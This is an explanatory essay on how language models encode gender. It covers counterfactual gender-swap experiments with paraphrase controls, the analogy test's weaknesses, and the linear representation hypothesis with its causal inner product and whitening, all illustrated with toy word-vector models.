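| "Is this patient male?" | Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 0% |

The difference between the gender swap and the paraphrase is well within what chance would produce for the smaller diagnosis model, and statistically significant but small for the larger one. Without the paraphrases, a reader would have concluded that the smaller model changed one diagnosis in seven because of the patient's gender.

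The king and queen test is closer to "Is this patient male?" than to the diagnoses, because the right answer depends on gender, so we should expect a large effect. We still need the control, which could be to reword "He is the monarch of England," as "He is England's monarch," and measure how far the log-odds of *queen* against *king* move. If rewording moves them by 0.3, we can safely attribute an effect of 4 to gender, but not if it moves them by 3. The gender swap also has a predictable direction, since "She" should raise *queen* every time, while rewordings should raise it about as often as they lower it.

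A second experiment shows why log-odds are a better measure than changed answers. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of professor against nurse by about 0.5 in both models, but it changed the answer only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so a shift of 0.5 almost never changed their sign. Likewise, a change to a prompt might raise the log-odds of *queen* against *king* from −6 to −2. *King* would still be the more probable word, so someone who looked only at the top word would miss the effect.

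Yang and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, which comparing against paraphrases doesn't resolve. An experimenter has to choose particular words to change gender in a text, and changing "he" to "she" is a different edit from changing "this man" to "this woman" or "a father" to "a mother". "The effect of gender" has no single value until someone specifies the edit. One remedy is to try several wordings and see whether the effect stays roughly the same. Some paraphrases probably also alter the meaning, which if anything makes the test too strict, so a gender swap that changes the output no more than the paraphrases do may still have a small effect.

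### Whose pronoun is it?

Even a large and reliable effect may not mean that the model has linked "she" to the monarch. The model might make *queen* more likely after any "she", even one that refers to someone else. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, ran a very similar test with pronouns. They gave five open models sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair" and asked for "he" or "she". Before some of these, they placed a sentence about the same two people in which a pronoun, such as "her" in "her car", referred to the customer.

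A feminine pronoun for the customer made the models more likely to choose "she" for the mechanic, even though the customer's gender is no evidence of the mechanic's. In most of the models, the irrelevant pronoun became a better predictor of the answer than the grammar of the sentence or stereotypes about the job. Unrelated sentences without pronouns had much less effect. The models weren't just repeating the last pronoun, since in 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, the pronoun affected the answers in a way that plain repetition could not explain.

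Trinley and colleagues studied prompts that give the person's pronoun. "The technician thought that he had been having a bad day" settles which pronoun to use later, and people hardly ever get it wrong. In earlier work, a single sentence about somebody else with a different pronoun cut models' accuracy by 34%. Trinley and colleagues modelled the choices of ten models as a mixture of three tendencies: using the pronoun attached to the technician, the latest pronoun, or the stereotypical pronoun for the job. The mixture closely matched the models' actual probabilities, with scores between 0.915 and 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score stayed at 0.915 without the first tendency and fell to 0.700 without the other two. The sentences came from templates, and models might give the attached pronoun more weight in ordinary prose.

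The same design would work for *king* and *queen*, though neither study used them. The prompt needs to mention two people, for example "He is the monarch and she is the ambassador. The crown belongs to the". The table gives invented log-odds of *queen* against *king* for two imaginary models, one that keeps track of the monarch and one that follows the latest pronoun.

| Monarch | Ambassador | Tracks the monarch | Follows the latest pronoun |
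|---|---|---|---|
| he | he | −2 | −2 |
| she | she | 2 | 2 |
| he | she | −2 | 2 |
| she | he | 2 | −2 |

The original test has only one person, so like the first two rows it can't distinguish between these models. Another option is to use prompts that signal gender without a pronoun. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) measures the probabilities of "a man", "a woman" and terms such as "genderqueer" after texts that mention sex characteristics, for example testosterone or oestrogen. In every such context, the most probable of these terms was "a man" or "a woman" for all the models tested. Comparing only those two would therefore have included the most probable term, but missed any changes in the probabilities of the others.

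### Where and how the model holds gender

A large effect that remains after these controls shows that the output depends on the gender in the prompt. It does not show where in the network this dependence arises or how the vectors represent gender. In 2020, Vig and colleagues began to trace where it arises by following gender bias through individual neurons and attention heads.

A second toy model has the word vectors *king* (−1, 0), *queen* (1, 0), *roi* (1, 2) and *reine* (3, 2), and it turns the "He" prompt into (−1, 0) and the "She" prompt into (1, −2). The scores are the same as in the first model: 1, −1, −1 and −3 after "He", and −1, 1, −3 and −1 after "She". In both models, the swap raises the score of *queen* relative to *king* by 4, and each French word still scores 2 below its English counterpart. But the swap changes only one number of the context vector in the first model and both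 numbers in the second.

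## Whether all gender pairs point the same way

The two toy models store different numbers, but in both models *queen* − *king* and *reine* − *roi* each equal (2, 0). Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found something close to this in a real model, a small neural network they trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. In that model, as in Word2Vec, *king* − *man* + *woman* was very close to *queen*.

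They turned the observation into a test. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", their program scales every word's vector to length one, computes *king* − *man* + *woman*, and finds the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. It measures the angle by its cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. With vectors of 1,600 numbers, the program answered almost 40% of 8,000 questions correctly, where guessing would have got a small fraction of a percent. Those questions were about grammar ("good is to better as rough is to what?"), so the king and queen example did not count towards the score.

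The vectors also came from the input side of the network, so the result is only indirect evidence about the word vectors γ that determine the output.

### Problems with the analogy test

Standard programs for the analogy test exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) allowed those words and reran the Google test, a widely used set of analogy questions, on Word2Vec vectors built from news articles. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21. In most of the failures, the program returned the second word of the question, such as answering "king" to "man is to king as woman is to what?"

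Adding the step from *man* to *woman* to *king* usually gives a vector that is still closest to *king*, because the step is too small or points in the wrong direction. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) argues that the arithmetic fails because the step differs too much from one word pair to another. It adds that the vectors may still contain regularities that the test measures badly.

The method may find the right answer even if the step contributes nothing. If the search starts near *king* and excludes *king* itself, the nearest remaining word may be *queen* regardless of what we add or subtract. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) therefore recommends comparing the method with baselines that ignore the difference between *man* and *woman*. It also reverses each question, which should leave the accuracy unchanged if the differences are consistent.

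The choice of questions matters just as much. Capitals and their countries make up 57% of the Google test's questions about meaning, and models do well on them. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built the larger BATS set, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. GloVe, which derives word vectors from counts of which words occur near each other, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogies, according to Lee and colleagues. When Gladkova and colleagues trained it on their own five-billion-word corpus, it scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. The vectors were the same, so the difference in scores must come from the questions.

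Gender was one of the 40 relations. With the input words excluded, a second kind of model, which compresses a table of word counts, got at most 25% of the male–female questions right, compared with 71% for regular plurals.

### One direction for every pair

Park, Choe and Veitch ask about the differences themselves, with no search for a nearest word. A concept W has a direction γ̄ in the space of word vectors if, for every counterfactual pair,

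γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = αγ̄, with α > 0.

The number α may differ from pair to pair, but it must be positive. If the difference between *woman* and *man* pointed the opposite way from the difference between *queen* and *king*, a context that favoured *queen* would also favour *man*. The formal definition requires the differences to lie in the cone of positive multiples of γ̄ "almost surely", meaning with probability one for a randomly drawn pair.

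This condition is weaker than the one the analogy test relies on, which also requires the differences within pairs to have similar lengths. If we add *man* (−0.5, 0) and *woman* (0.5, 0) to the first toy model, their difference is (1, 0), half as long as the (2, 0) between *king* and *queen*, and all the pairs have the direction γ̄ = (1, 0). But "man is to *roi* as woman is to what?" gives (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2), which is halfway between *roi* and *reine*. If the difference between *man* and *woman* were any shorter, the answer would be *roi* again.

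A shared direction is worth having because of what it implies for the model's predictions. Suppose we know that the next word is either *king* or *queen*, and write p for the probability that it is *queen*. The logit of p is log [p / (1 − p)]. Then, for any context vector λ,

logit p = log [P(queen) / P(king)]

= λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

= α λ·γ̄.

The first line holds because 1 − p is the probability of *king*, the second because the normaliser cancels, and the third by the definition of the direction. This is the whole proof of what Park, Choe and Veitch call the measurement theorem. (Their sentence explaining it gives the probability of *king*, but with male at 0 the formula gives that of *queen*.)

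In the toy model, λ·γ̄ is −1 after "He" and 1 after "She". The female share is the probability of the female word, given that the output is one of the pair.

| Pair | Difference | α | Log-odds after "He" | Log-odds after "She" | Female share after "He" | Female share after "She" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king, queen | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| roi, reine | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
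| man, woman | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 |

The pair with the shorter difference has log-odds half as large as the others, but it always favors the same gender. If its difference were (1, 1) instead, a French text about a man, with the context vector (−1, 1), would give log-odds of −1 + 1 = 0, and *woman* would be as probable as *man*. The language of the text would then affect the choice of gender.

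Taken literally, the theorem is too strict for English. After "In chess, the most powerful piece is the", a good model should give *queen* a much higher probability than *king*. If the differences were exactly parallel, the same context would have to favour *woman* over *man* and *actress* over *actor*. All four of those words are very unlikely there, so the mistake would barely increase the model's loss.

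Parallel differences don't depend on how a model stores its numbers. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a 2024 theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. The two toy models, for example, give the same probabilities, and the English and French gender differences are parallel in both. By the formula, when two differences are parallel, the log-odds of one pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other in every context. The reverse also holds if the context vectors cover every direction in the space. Someone who could see only a model's probabilities could therefore look for a gender direction by checking whether the log-odds of *woman* against *man* stay in proportion to those of *queen* against *king*.

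### The projection test on LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch looked directly at the word vectors in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For each of their 27 concepts, they estimated a direction by averaging the vector differences over all the word pairs and scaling the result to length one. They then projected each pair's difference onto the concept's direction to measure how far the difference extends in that direction. They measured lengths and projections with an inner product based on the covariance of the word vectors. For comparison, they projected the differences for 100,000 random word pairs.

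Park, Choe and Veitch tested each pair against an average recomputed from the other pairs only, because including the pair would partly compare it with itself. If the 11 gender differences had equal lengths and were all perpendicular to one another, each would still have a cosine of 1/√11 ≈ 0.30 with the average of all 11. For a concept with four pairs, the cosine would be 0.5. By contrast, two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value.

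For 26 of the 27 concepts, gender among them, the counterfactual pairs extended much further along the direction than the random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as *bus* and *seats*. (The appendix is less definite, and gives thing⇒part as one example of a concept without a direction.)

This is good evidence that the female words share something the male words lack, but weaker evidence that the differences are parallel, because a projection ignores everything at right angles to the direction. In the toy model, the difference between *queen* and *king* is (2, 0), and between *reine* and *king* it is (2, 2). Both have a projection of 2 onto (1, 0), but the second also changes the language and points 45 degrees away from (1, 0).

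Averaging also loses the pairing. The average of the differences equals the average female vector minus the average male vector, so pairing *king* with *actress* and *actor* with *queen* would give the same direction. Any two lists of words that form separate groups should pass the test, however the words are paired. That could explain why thing⇒colour passed with pairs as odd as *ant* and *black*. The second words are all colours, so every difference includes a step from things in general to colours in general. The parts of things have less in common, which may be why thing⇒part failed.

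A more demanding test would compare matched pairs with mismatched ones. If gender has a direction in the full sense, the difference between *queen* and *king* should be closer in angle to the difference between *woman* and *man* than the difference between *actress* and *king* is. Without such a comparison, it is safest to treat each gender difference as a shared part plus a remainder r of unknown size. The remainder adds λ·r to the pair's log-odds. This term is harmless where it is small, but misleading in contexts like the chess one, where it outweighs the shared part's contribution.

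### Reading a concept from the context

The measurement theorem also predicts that a direction computed from word pairs alone will work as a probe on context vectors. The sign of λ·γ̄ should show which value of the concept the context favours.

Park, Choe and Veitch tried this with French⇒Spanish. They computed λ·γ̄ for a little over 200 Wikipedia passages of random length in each language, none of which had been used to compute the direction. The values were mostly negative for French passages and positive for Spanish ones, as the theorem predicts. The male⇒female direction did not predict the language, since its values for French and Spanish passages overlapped.

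The gender direction does not separate French from Spanish, which is the right result, whereas a probe fitted to passages might have confused gender with language. But a random direction would probably fail too, so the experiment shows only that the gender direction does not detect language. Testing whether it detects gender would require passages about men and passages about women, and the study's passages covered only four pairs of languages.

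Newer models give similar results. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) repeats both tests on Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B, with 28 pairings of eight European languages and three other concepts. Gender pairs separated cleanly from random pairs. Most language pairings separated partly, and close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish separated more weakly but still better than chance. The gender direction again gave overlapping values for French and Spanish passages.

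In the same study, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French passages from Spanish ones, although neither language is part of that concept. Directions can therefore pick up a related concept they were not meant for, which makes the overlap for gender more informative, since the gender direction did not pick up language. Marinov and colleagues treat their word pairs as approximations because they used Google Translate for four of the languages. All eight languages use the Latin alphabet. The newer results show that LLaMA-2 is not a special case, but they rely on the same projection test and share its weakness, so they don't settle how nearly parallel the differences are.

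### Why the differences line up

No one programs a language model to store gender as a direction, so this must come from the text or the training. Jiang and colleagues offer one explanation based on each. They use a simplified language in which every word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royalty and gender, and a context determines some of these concepts and leaves the others open.

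The explanation from the text starts with contexts that leave gender open. Suppose that in all of them the log-odds of female against male are the same, whatever the other concepts are, and that the model has learnt this. Then for each such context vector λ,

λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ·(γ(woman) − γ(man)).

If we subtract one side from the other, the gap between the two differences has a dot product of zero with every one of these context vectors. The two differences therefore point the same way within the space that those vectors span. The condition holds if gender is independent of everything else in the training text. In real text it is not, since rulers in books are mostly men and nurses mostly women, and Jiang and colleagues accept that the assumption is strong.

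Their other explanation doesn't need that assumption. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, repeatedly makes small changes to the model's numbers in the direction that reduces its errors fastest. When a context settles the gender, the word of the wrong gender should have almost no probability. Softmax can never make a probability exactly zero, so training keeps lengthening the difference between the two words' vectors to bring it closer to zero. The same contexts affect every pair, and in the long run they lengthen all the differences in the same direction.

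We can watch this happen in the toy model. Keep the context vectors after "He" and "She" fixed at (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and suppose that early in training the difference between *queen* and *king* is (0.2, 0.5) and the difference between *woman* and *man* is (−0.3, −0.4). These point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.97. The error for a difference Δ, in the form that Jiang and colleagues analyse, is

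exp(−Δ·λ(She)) + exp(Δ·λ(He)).

Gradient descent with small steps makes the first number of each difference grow and the second shrink towards zero. When the first number reaches 2.2, the differences are (2.2, 0.07) and (2.2, −0.03), and their cosine is above 0.99. Both have turned towards (1, 0), the toy model's gender direction.

In simulations with three to seven hidden concepts, the differences for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 1. Jiang and colleagues had drawn the probabilities at random, so the log-odds generally did not match, which points to gradient descent as the main cause of the alignment. In LLaMA-2, differences for the same concept are far from perfectly aligned, though they align clearly better than differences for separate concepts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the complexity of real language partly explains this, and that an abstract concept need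 not fit into one dimension.

Another limit of the argument from gradient descent is that it covers every yes-or-no concept equally, so by itself it doesn't explain why gender should have a direction and thing⇒part should not.

### Relations without a direction

How often two words appear together may be part of the answer. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. They tested whether a single linear map could turn each musician's middle-layer vector into the final vector that predicts their instrument, such as "trumpet" for "Miles Davis". A shared difference is the simplest such map, one that adds the same vector to every input. They scored a map by using it to edit a musician's vector and counting how often the model then predicted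 a different instrument they had chosen, such as "guitar".

The scores rose with the number of times the two terms of a relation occurred together in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. The average score passed 0.9 once the pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times in the training of OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether this happened early or late in training. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the map scored only 44%. A model can thus complete a relation accurately without storing it in a linear form.

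Merullo and colleagues left out gender, and their evidence is a correlation across three models. Common relations may also be simpler; for example, each country has a single capital. If frequency does matter, gender should be among the easy cases, because *king* and *queen* almost certainly occur together far more than 4,000 times in any large training set. A rare pair such as *abbot* and *abbess* might fit the direction less well.

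Some concepts, however common, cannot have a direction. Take "one day later", with the pairs (Monday, Tuesday), (Tuesday, Wednesday) and so on to (Sunday, Monday). The seven differences sum to zero because the chain ends where it began. If each were a positive multiple of the same vector, their sum would be too, and so could not be zero. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists research that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles inside GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged in a spiral in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Gender as the pairs define it has only two values and no cycle, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

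A concept can also seem to lack a direction because the experimenter tested the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues describe work on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white pieces were 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%, because the model represented the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. A gender list that includes (he, her) runs a similar risk.

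## How to measure angles between concepts

If gender and language each have a direction, we can measure the angle between them. In the first toy model, the gender difference is (2, 0) and the language difference, *roi* minus *king*, is (0, 2), so the two are perpendicular. The second toy model gives every word the same probability as the first does in every context, but its language difference is (2, 2), which is 45 degrees from gender. The right angle in the first model therefore doesn't show that the model represents the two concepts separately.

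### Equal predictions, different angles

The second model is the first one after a change of coordinates. Multiply every word vector by the matrix

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]],

which adds a vector's second number to its first. *King* (−1, 0) and *queen* (1, 0) stay where they are, *roi* moves from (−1, 2) to (1, 2), and *reine* moves from (1, 2) to (3, 2). To keep the scores the same, we multiply every context vector by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ. Here that is [[1, 0], [−1, 1]], which subtracts the first number from the second. The "He" vector goes from (−1, −1) to (−1, 0), and the "She" vector from (1, −1) to (1, −2). The two changes cancel in every score:

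(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ·γ.

Multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix A leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, provided the context vectors are transformed to compensate. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one of the resulting models to another. Park, Choe and Veitch conclude that training determines the word vectors, at best, up to a transformation of this kind. Parallel differences between word vectors stay parallel under A, but angles can change, so "gender is perpendicular to language" has no meaning until we specify how to measure angles.

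The distortion can be as large as we like. If we replace the 1 in the top right corner of A with 10, the language difference becomes (20, 2), less than 6 degrees from the gender difference of (2, 0). The change in the context vector from "He" to "She" becomes (2, −20), which is 84 degrees from the gender difference between words. The predictions don't change. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves more generally that the direction that represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that reads it off, and that two different features can have almost the same direction. Neither can happen if all these vectors must have lengths close to 1. The toy example breaks that rule, since its language difference is now ten times as long as before, but the training objective doesn't enforce the rule either.

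### Choosing the right angles

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, from which lengths and angles follow. It has the form

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv,

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive squared length. The cosine of the angle between u and v is ⟨u, v⟩ divided by the product of their lengths. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

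Park, Choe and Veitch call an inner product causal if it makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts, those that can vary freely and independently, perpendicular. A causal inner product therefore makes gender and language perpendicular by definition, but whether one matrix M can do this for all separable pairs at once is a factual question. LLaMA-2's space has 4,096 dimensions, so it can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If a language had more than 4,096 concepts, all separable from one another and each with its own direction, no exact causal inner product could exist for LLaMA-2.

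Even if one exists, finding it directly would require estimating the directions of thousands of separable concepts and solving for M, but Park, Choe and Veitch had only 27 concepts. They instead assume that if a token is picked uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its language gives almost no information about its gender.

λ̄ denotes the direction in the space of context vectors that changes one concept without changing the concepts separable from it. In the second toy model, λ̄ is (1, −1) for gender and (0, 1) for language. The dot product of a word vector with the gender direction is −1 for *king* and *roi* and 1 for *queen* and *reine*. With the language direction, it is 0 for the English words and 2 for the French ones. Each combination of values occurs once, so the two dot products are independent. The theorem that follows only requires them to be uncorrelated.

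Suppose that a causal inner product exists, and that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, with directions that span the space. Put those directions, scaled to length one, into the columns of a matrix G. Park, Choe and Veitch's Theorem 3.4 then gives

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D.

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary, and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The simplest choice is to make D the identity matrix. Then M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, which we can compute from the model's stored word vectors without a list of concepts.

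In the second toy model, the average word vector is (1, 1), and the covariance matrix and its inverse are

Cov(γ) = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and Cov(γ)⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]].

Multiplying the language difference (2, 2) by the inverse covariance matrix gives (0, 2), whose dot product with the gender difference (2, 0) is 0, so the two differences are again at right angles. In the first model, the covariance matrix is already the identity, so the ordinary dot product gives the right answer. The two models agree because multiplying the word vectors by A turns the covariance into A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the two copies of A cancel when we measure an angle. An angle measured this way depends on the vocabulary and the predictions, but not on the choice of coordinates.

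Whitening is another way to do the same calculation. We multiply every word vector by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), which makes the covariance the identity, so the ordinary dot product is the right one. Whitening the second toy model gives back the first, rotated by about 27 degrees.

### What the assumption leaves open

Requiring every separable pair to be perpendicular doesn't fully determine M. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d − 1)/2 + d free parameters, and this requirement determines d(d − 1)/2 of them. The remaining d parameters (4,096 for LLaMA-2) are the entries of D, and Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for choosing these values.

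The free numbers set the length of each concept's direction. In the first toy model, M = [[1, 0], [0, 4]] keeps gender perpendicular to language, as the identity does, but doubles the length of every language difference. The difference between *reine* and *king*, (2, 2), involves both gender and language. Its angle with gender is 45 degrees under the identity and 63 degrees under M. So the choice of D changes the angles between concepts that overlap, but not the right angles.

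The assumption about random words can also fail. If we add a fifth word to the first toy model, another French noun for a man with the same vector as *roi*, the French words are more often male than the English ones. The estimated angle between gender and language then drops from 90 to about 80 degrees, although the log-odds among the original four words haven't changed. A real vocabulary is much larger, and its imbalances are presumably smaller for most pairs of concepts, but the estimate still weights rare tokens and fragments of words as heavily as *king*.

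### From word vectors to context vectors

The main use of the causal inner product is to convert a direction for reading a concept into one for changing it. A gender direction computed from word pairs is in the space of word vectors and can be used to read gender from a context. To change the gender, an experimenter needs a direction to add to the context vector. Adding it must raise the log-odds of *queen* against *king* without changing the log-odds of any separable pair. The direction must therefore have a positive dot product with gender's word direction and a dot product of zero with the word direction of each separable concept.

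Theorem 3.2 in Park, Choe and Veitch's paper states that multiplying a concept's word direction by M gives this vector, provided that the concept and those separable from it together span the space. By definition, the causal inner product of gender with itself is positive, and with any separable concept it is zero. Multiplying the gender direction by M gives a context vector whose ordinary dot products with the word directions equal these causal inner products. After whitening, the word direction and the context direction are the same.

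In the second toy model, Cov(γ)⁻¹ times (2, 0) is (2, −2), which is proportional to (1, −1) and equals the difference between the "She" and "He" vectors. Adding (2, −2) to the "He" vector, (−1, 0), gives (1, −2), where *queen* has a probability of 0.776. Adding the word difference (2, 0) without the conversion gives (1, 0) instead. This changes the language as well as the gender, and the most probable word is *reine*, at 0.776. In the five-word example, the conversion is slightly wrong because the estimated direction is proportional to (6, 1) instead of (1, 0). Adding enough of it to raise the log-odds of *queen* against *king* by 4 also nearly doubles the odds of French against English.

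The choice of D matters little for the concepts in the theorem, because a different D changes the length of the converted vector but not its direction, and the experimenter has to choose how much of the vector to add anyway.

### Twenty-seven concepts in two models

Park, Choe and Veitch checked their estimate by computing the causal inner product between each pair of their 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. They plotted the absolute values as a heatmap with one cell per pair. Because each direction has length one, each value is the absolute cosine of the angle between two directions, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. Most of the 351 pairs had values near 0.

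The exceptions form blocks. Ten concepts about verbs overlap with one another, and so do the four language concepts. Some of this overlap arises because English⇒French and French⇒German are both differences that involve the French words. Even if the English, French and German words had unrelated random vectors of equal length, the two differences would have a cosine of −0.5, which the heatmap would show as 0.5. The same applies to verb⇒Ving, Ving⇒Ved and verb⇒Ved, which connect three forms of the same verbs. To the extent that the lists share words, such a block would appear whatever the model had learnt.

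Shared words are less likely to explain the overlap between capitalisation and three of the language concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch suggest that the overlap arises because languages capitalise differently. German capitalises every noun, for instance, while English capitalises only proper nouns. French and Spanish follow similar rules, and French⇒Spanish is the one language concept that doesn't overlap with capitalisation. In their example pairs, going from *April* to *avril*, or from *ami* to *Freund*, changes the first letter's case along with the language.

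The heatmap of ordinary angles for LLaMA-2 looked better than they had expected, with most separable concepts close to perpendicular. They suspect that the way training starts, or some side effect of training, tends to produce word vectors that vary about equally in all directions, as in the first toy model. But the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many separable concepts under the ordinary dot product, and much less under the causal one. English⇒French overlapped little with the other language concepts under the ordinary product. Under the causal product it overlapped strongly with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, but hardly at all with German⇒Spanish, which doesn't involve French.

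In Google's Gemma-2B, the causal angles again showed a sensible pattern, but the ordinary ones did not. Gemma uses the same vectors for a word at the input and at the output, so the position of the origin may matter for Gemma in a way it doesn't for LLaMA-2. Gemma resembles the second toy model, and ordinary cosines between its word directions are likely to be misleading.

Park, Choe and Veitch also checked their assumption across LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens. The readings for gender and for English⇒French were uncorrelated, while those for two verb concepts were correlated. This check only repeats two of the heatmap's cells in another form, because with M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the covariance between two such readings equals the causal inner product of the two directions.

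### Would nonsense concepts look the same?

The near-zero cells are evidence only if they could have come out otherwise. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025) that they could not. They mainly criticize Park and colleagues' later work, which extended the theory from pairs to categories. After whitening Gemma's word vectors, Park and colleagues found that the vector for *animal* was perpendicular to the step from *animal* to *mammal*. They also found that categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish sit at the corners of a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron.

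Golechha and colleagues ran the same analysis on five made-up categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, and still found the same right angles and simplices. Joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions, were also perpendicular, as were concepts in an untrained matrix of random numbers. The researchers conclude that whitening a space with so many dimensions makes almost everything nearly perpendicular.

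In the extreme case of a model with fewer words than dimensions, whitening would normally put all the words at equal distances from one another, and any two differences with no word in common would be exactly perpendicular. Gender would be perpendicular to language, but also to any nonsense concept, and *queen* minus *king* would be perpendicular even to *woman* minus *man*. LLaMA-2 has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't go that far. But random directions there are almost perpendicular anyway, and in Gemma-2B, with 2,048 dimensions, their typical cosine is still only 0.022. An angle is therefore evidence of separability only if it is closer to 90 degrees than would be expected by chance, and a coloured cell near zero doesn't show that.

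This objection seems right about the near-zero cells, which are poor evidence about the model. It is weaker against the claim that gender has a direction at all. The projection test used the same inner product, and the gender pairs still stood out from random ones, so whitening had not made everything perpendicular. The conversion in Theorem 3.2 also remains useful. When an experimenter adds the converted gender vector to a context, the log-odds of any other pair of words change in proportion to the causal inner product between gender and that pair's difference. If nearly all of those differences are nearly perpendicular to gender, the vector can change gender with little effect on the log-odds of other pairs.

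According to the critics, Park and colleagues made two points in an email reply. First, joy and sadness are separable because some contexts should make both words more likely, so there is no reason to expect their directions to be opposite. This follows from the definition, but it also means that subtracting a sadness vector would not make a text joyful, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to steer both ways. Second, they offered better controls that use random shuffling. In a talk on the categories paper, they compared the cosines between WordNet categories with the distances between those categories in the WordNet tree, and showed the cosines from shuffled vectors alongside. This kind of control is the right answer to the objection because it tests whether departures from a right angle follow meaning, as they would not with random vectors.

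### Evidence from the departures

Marinov and colleagues take the same approach with their 28 language pairings. They accept that whitening alone can make directions nearly perpendicular, and look at which pairs deviate. The overlaps in Qwen3-4B followed the known relationships between languages. Some of this overlap is arithmetic, since 168 of the 378 comparisons are between pairings that share a language. Marinov and colleagues also found larger values for languages that the model represents poorly, which could reflect noise in the word lists rather than kinship. Their better evidence is that the four Germanic languages form a simplex in which the more closely related ones are nearer to each other. Random categories also form simplices, but whitening doesn't explain why Dutch is positioned according to its relationships with the other languages.

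*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* predicts from how often words occur together that the directions along which word vectors vary most will separate broad categories first, then finer ones, and finds this pattern in language models. The hierarchy in the vectors is therefore real, but it need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

Sparse autoencoders also provide evidence. These small networks learn to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, trained one on 186,032 word vectors from Gemma 2-2B. With whitened vectors, the dictionary entries for *Queen* included one for forms of *king*, one for words such as *lady* and *girl*, and one for tokens like *qu*. Without whitening,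 the entries had no coherent meaning.

The result is striking, but it relies on researchers, including Park and Veitch, inspecting examples. It also has a more mundane possible explanation. An autoencoder is trained to reduce its ordinary squared error, and if a few directions vary far more than the rest, they dominate that error. Whitening removes the imbalance, which might help even if the new right angles have nothing to do with causal separability.

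In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) ran a control for this kind of explanation in a different setting, where they tried to transfer concept directions from one language to another. They whitened each language's space, rotated one to match the other, and measured how close the transferred direction came to the target language's own. They then repeated this with fake covariance matrices, which stretched space by the same amounts as the real ones but in random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real matrices beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and the fake ones beat it in 51.0%.

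This counts against the idea that the covariance captures something that languages share, but the theory doesn't imply that it does. Neither kind of whitening improved on the plain rotation, so the test had little chance of distinguishing real whitening from fake. Acharya and colleagues also didn't subtract the average word vector. Without that step, adding the same constant to every word vector can change an angle without changing any probability. In the first toy model, adding (1, 1) to every word vector would change their version of the angle between gender and language from 90 degrees to 129.

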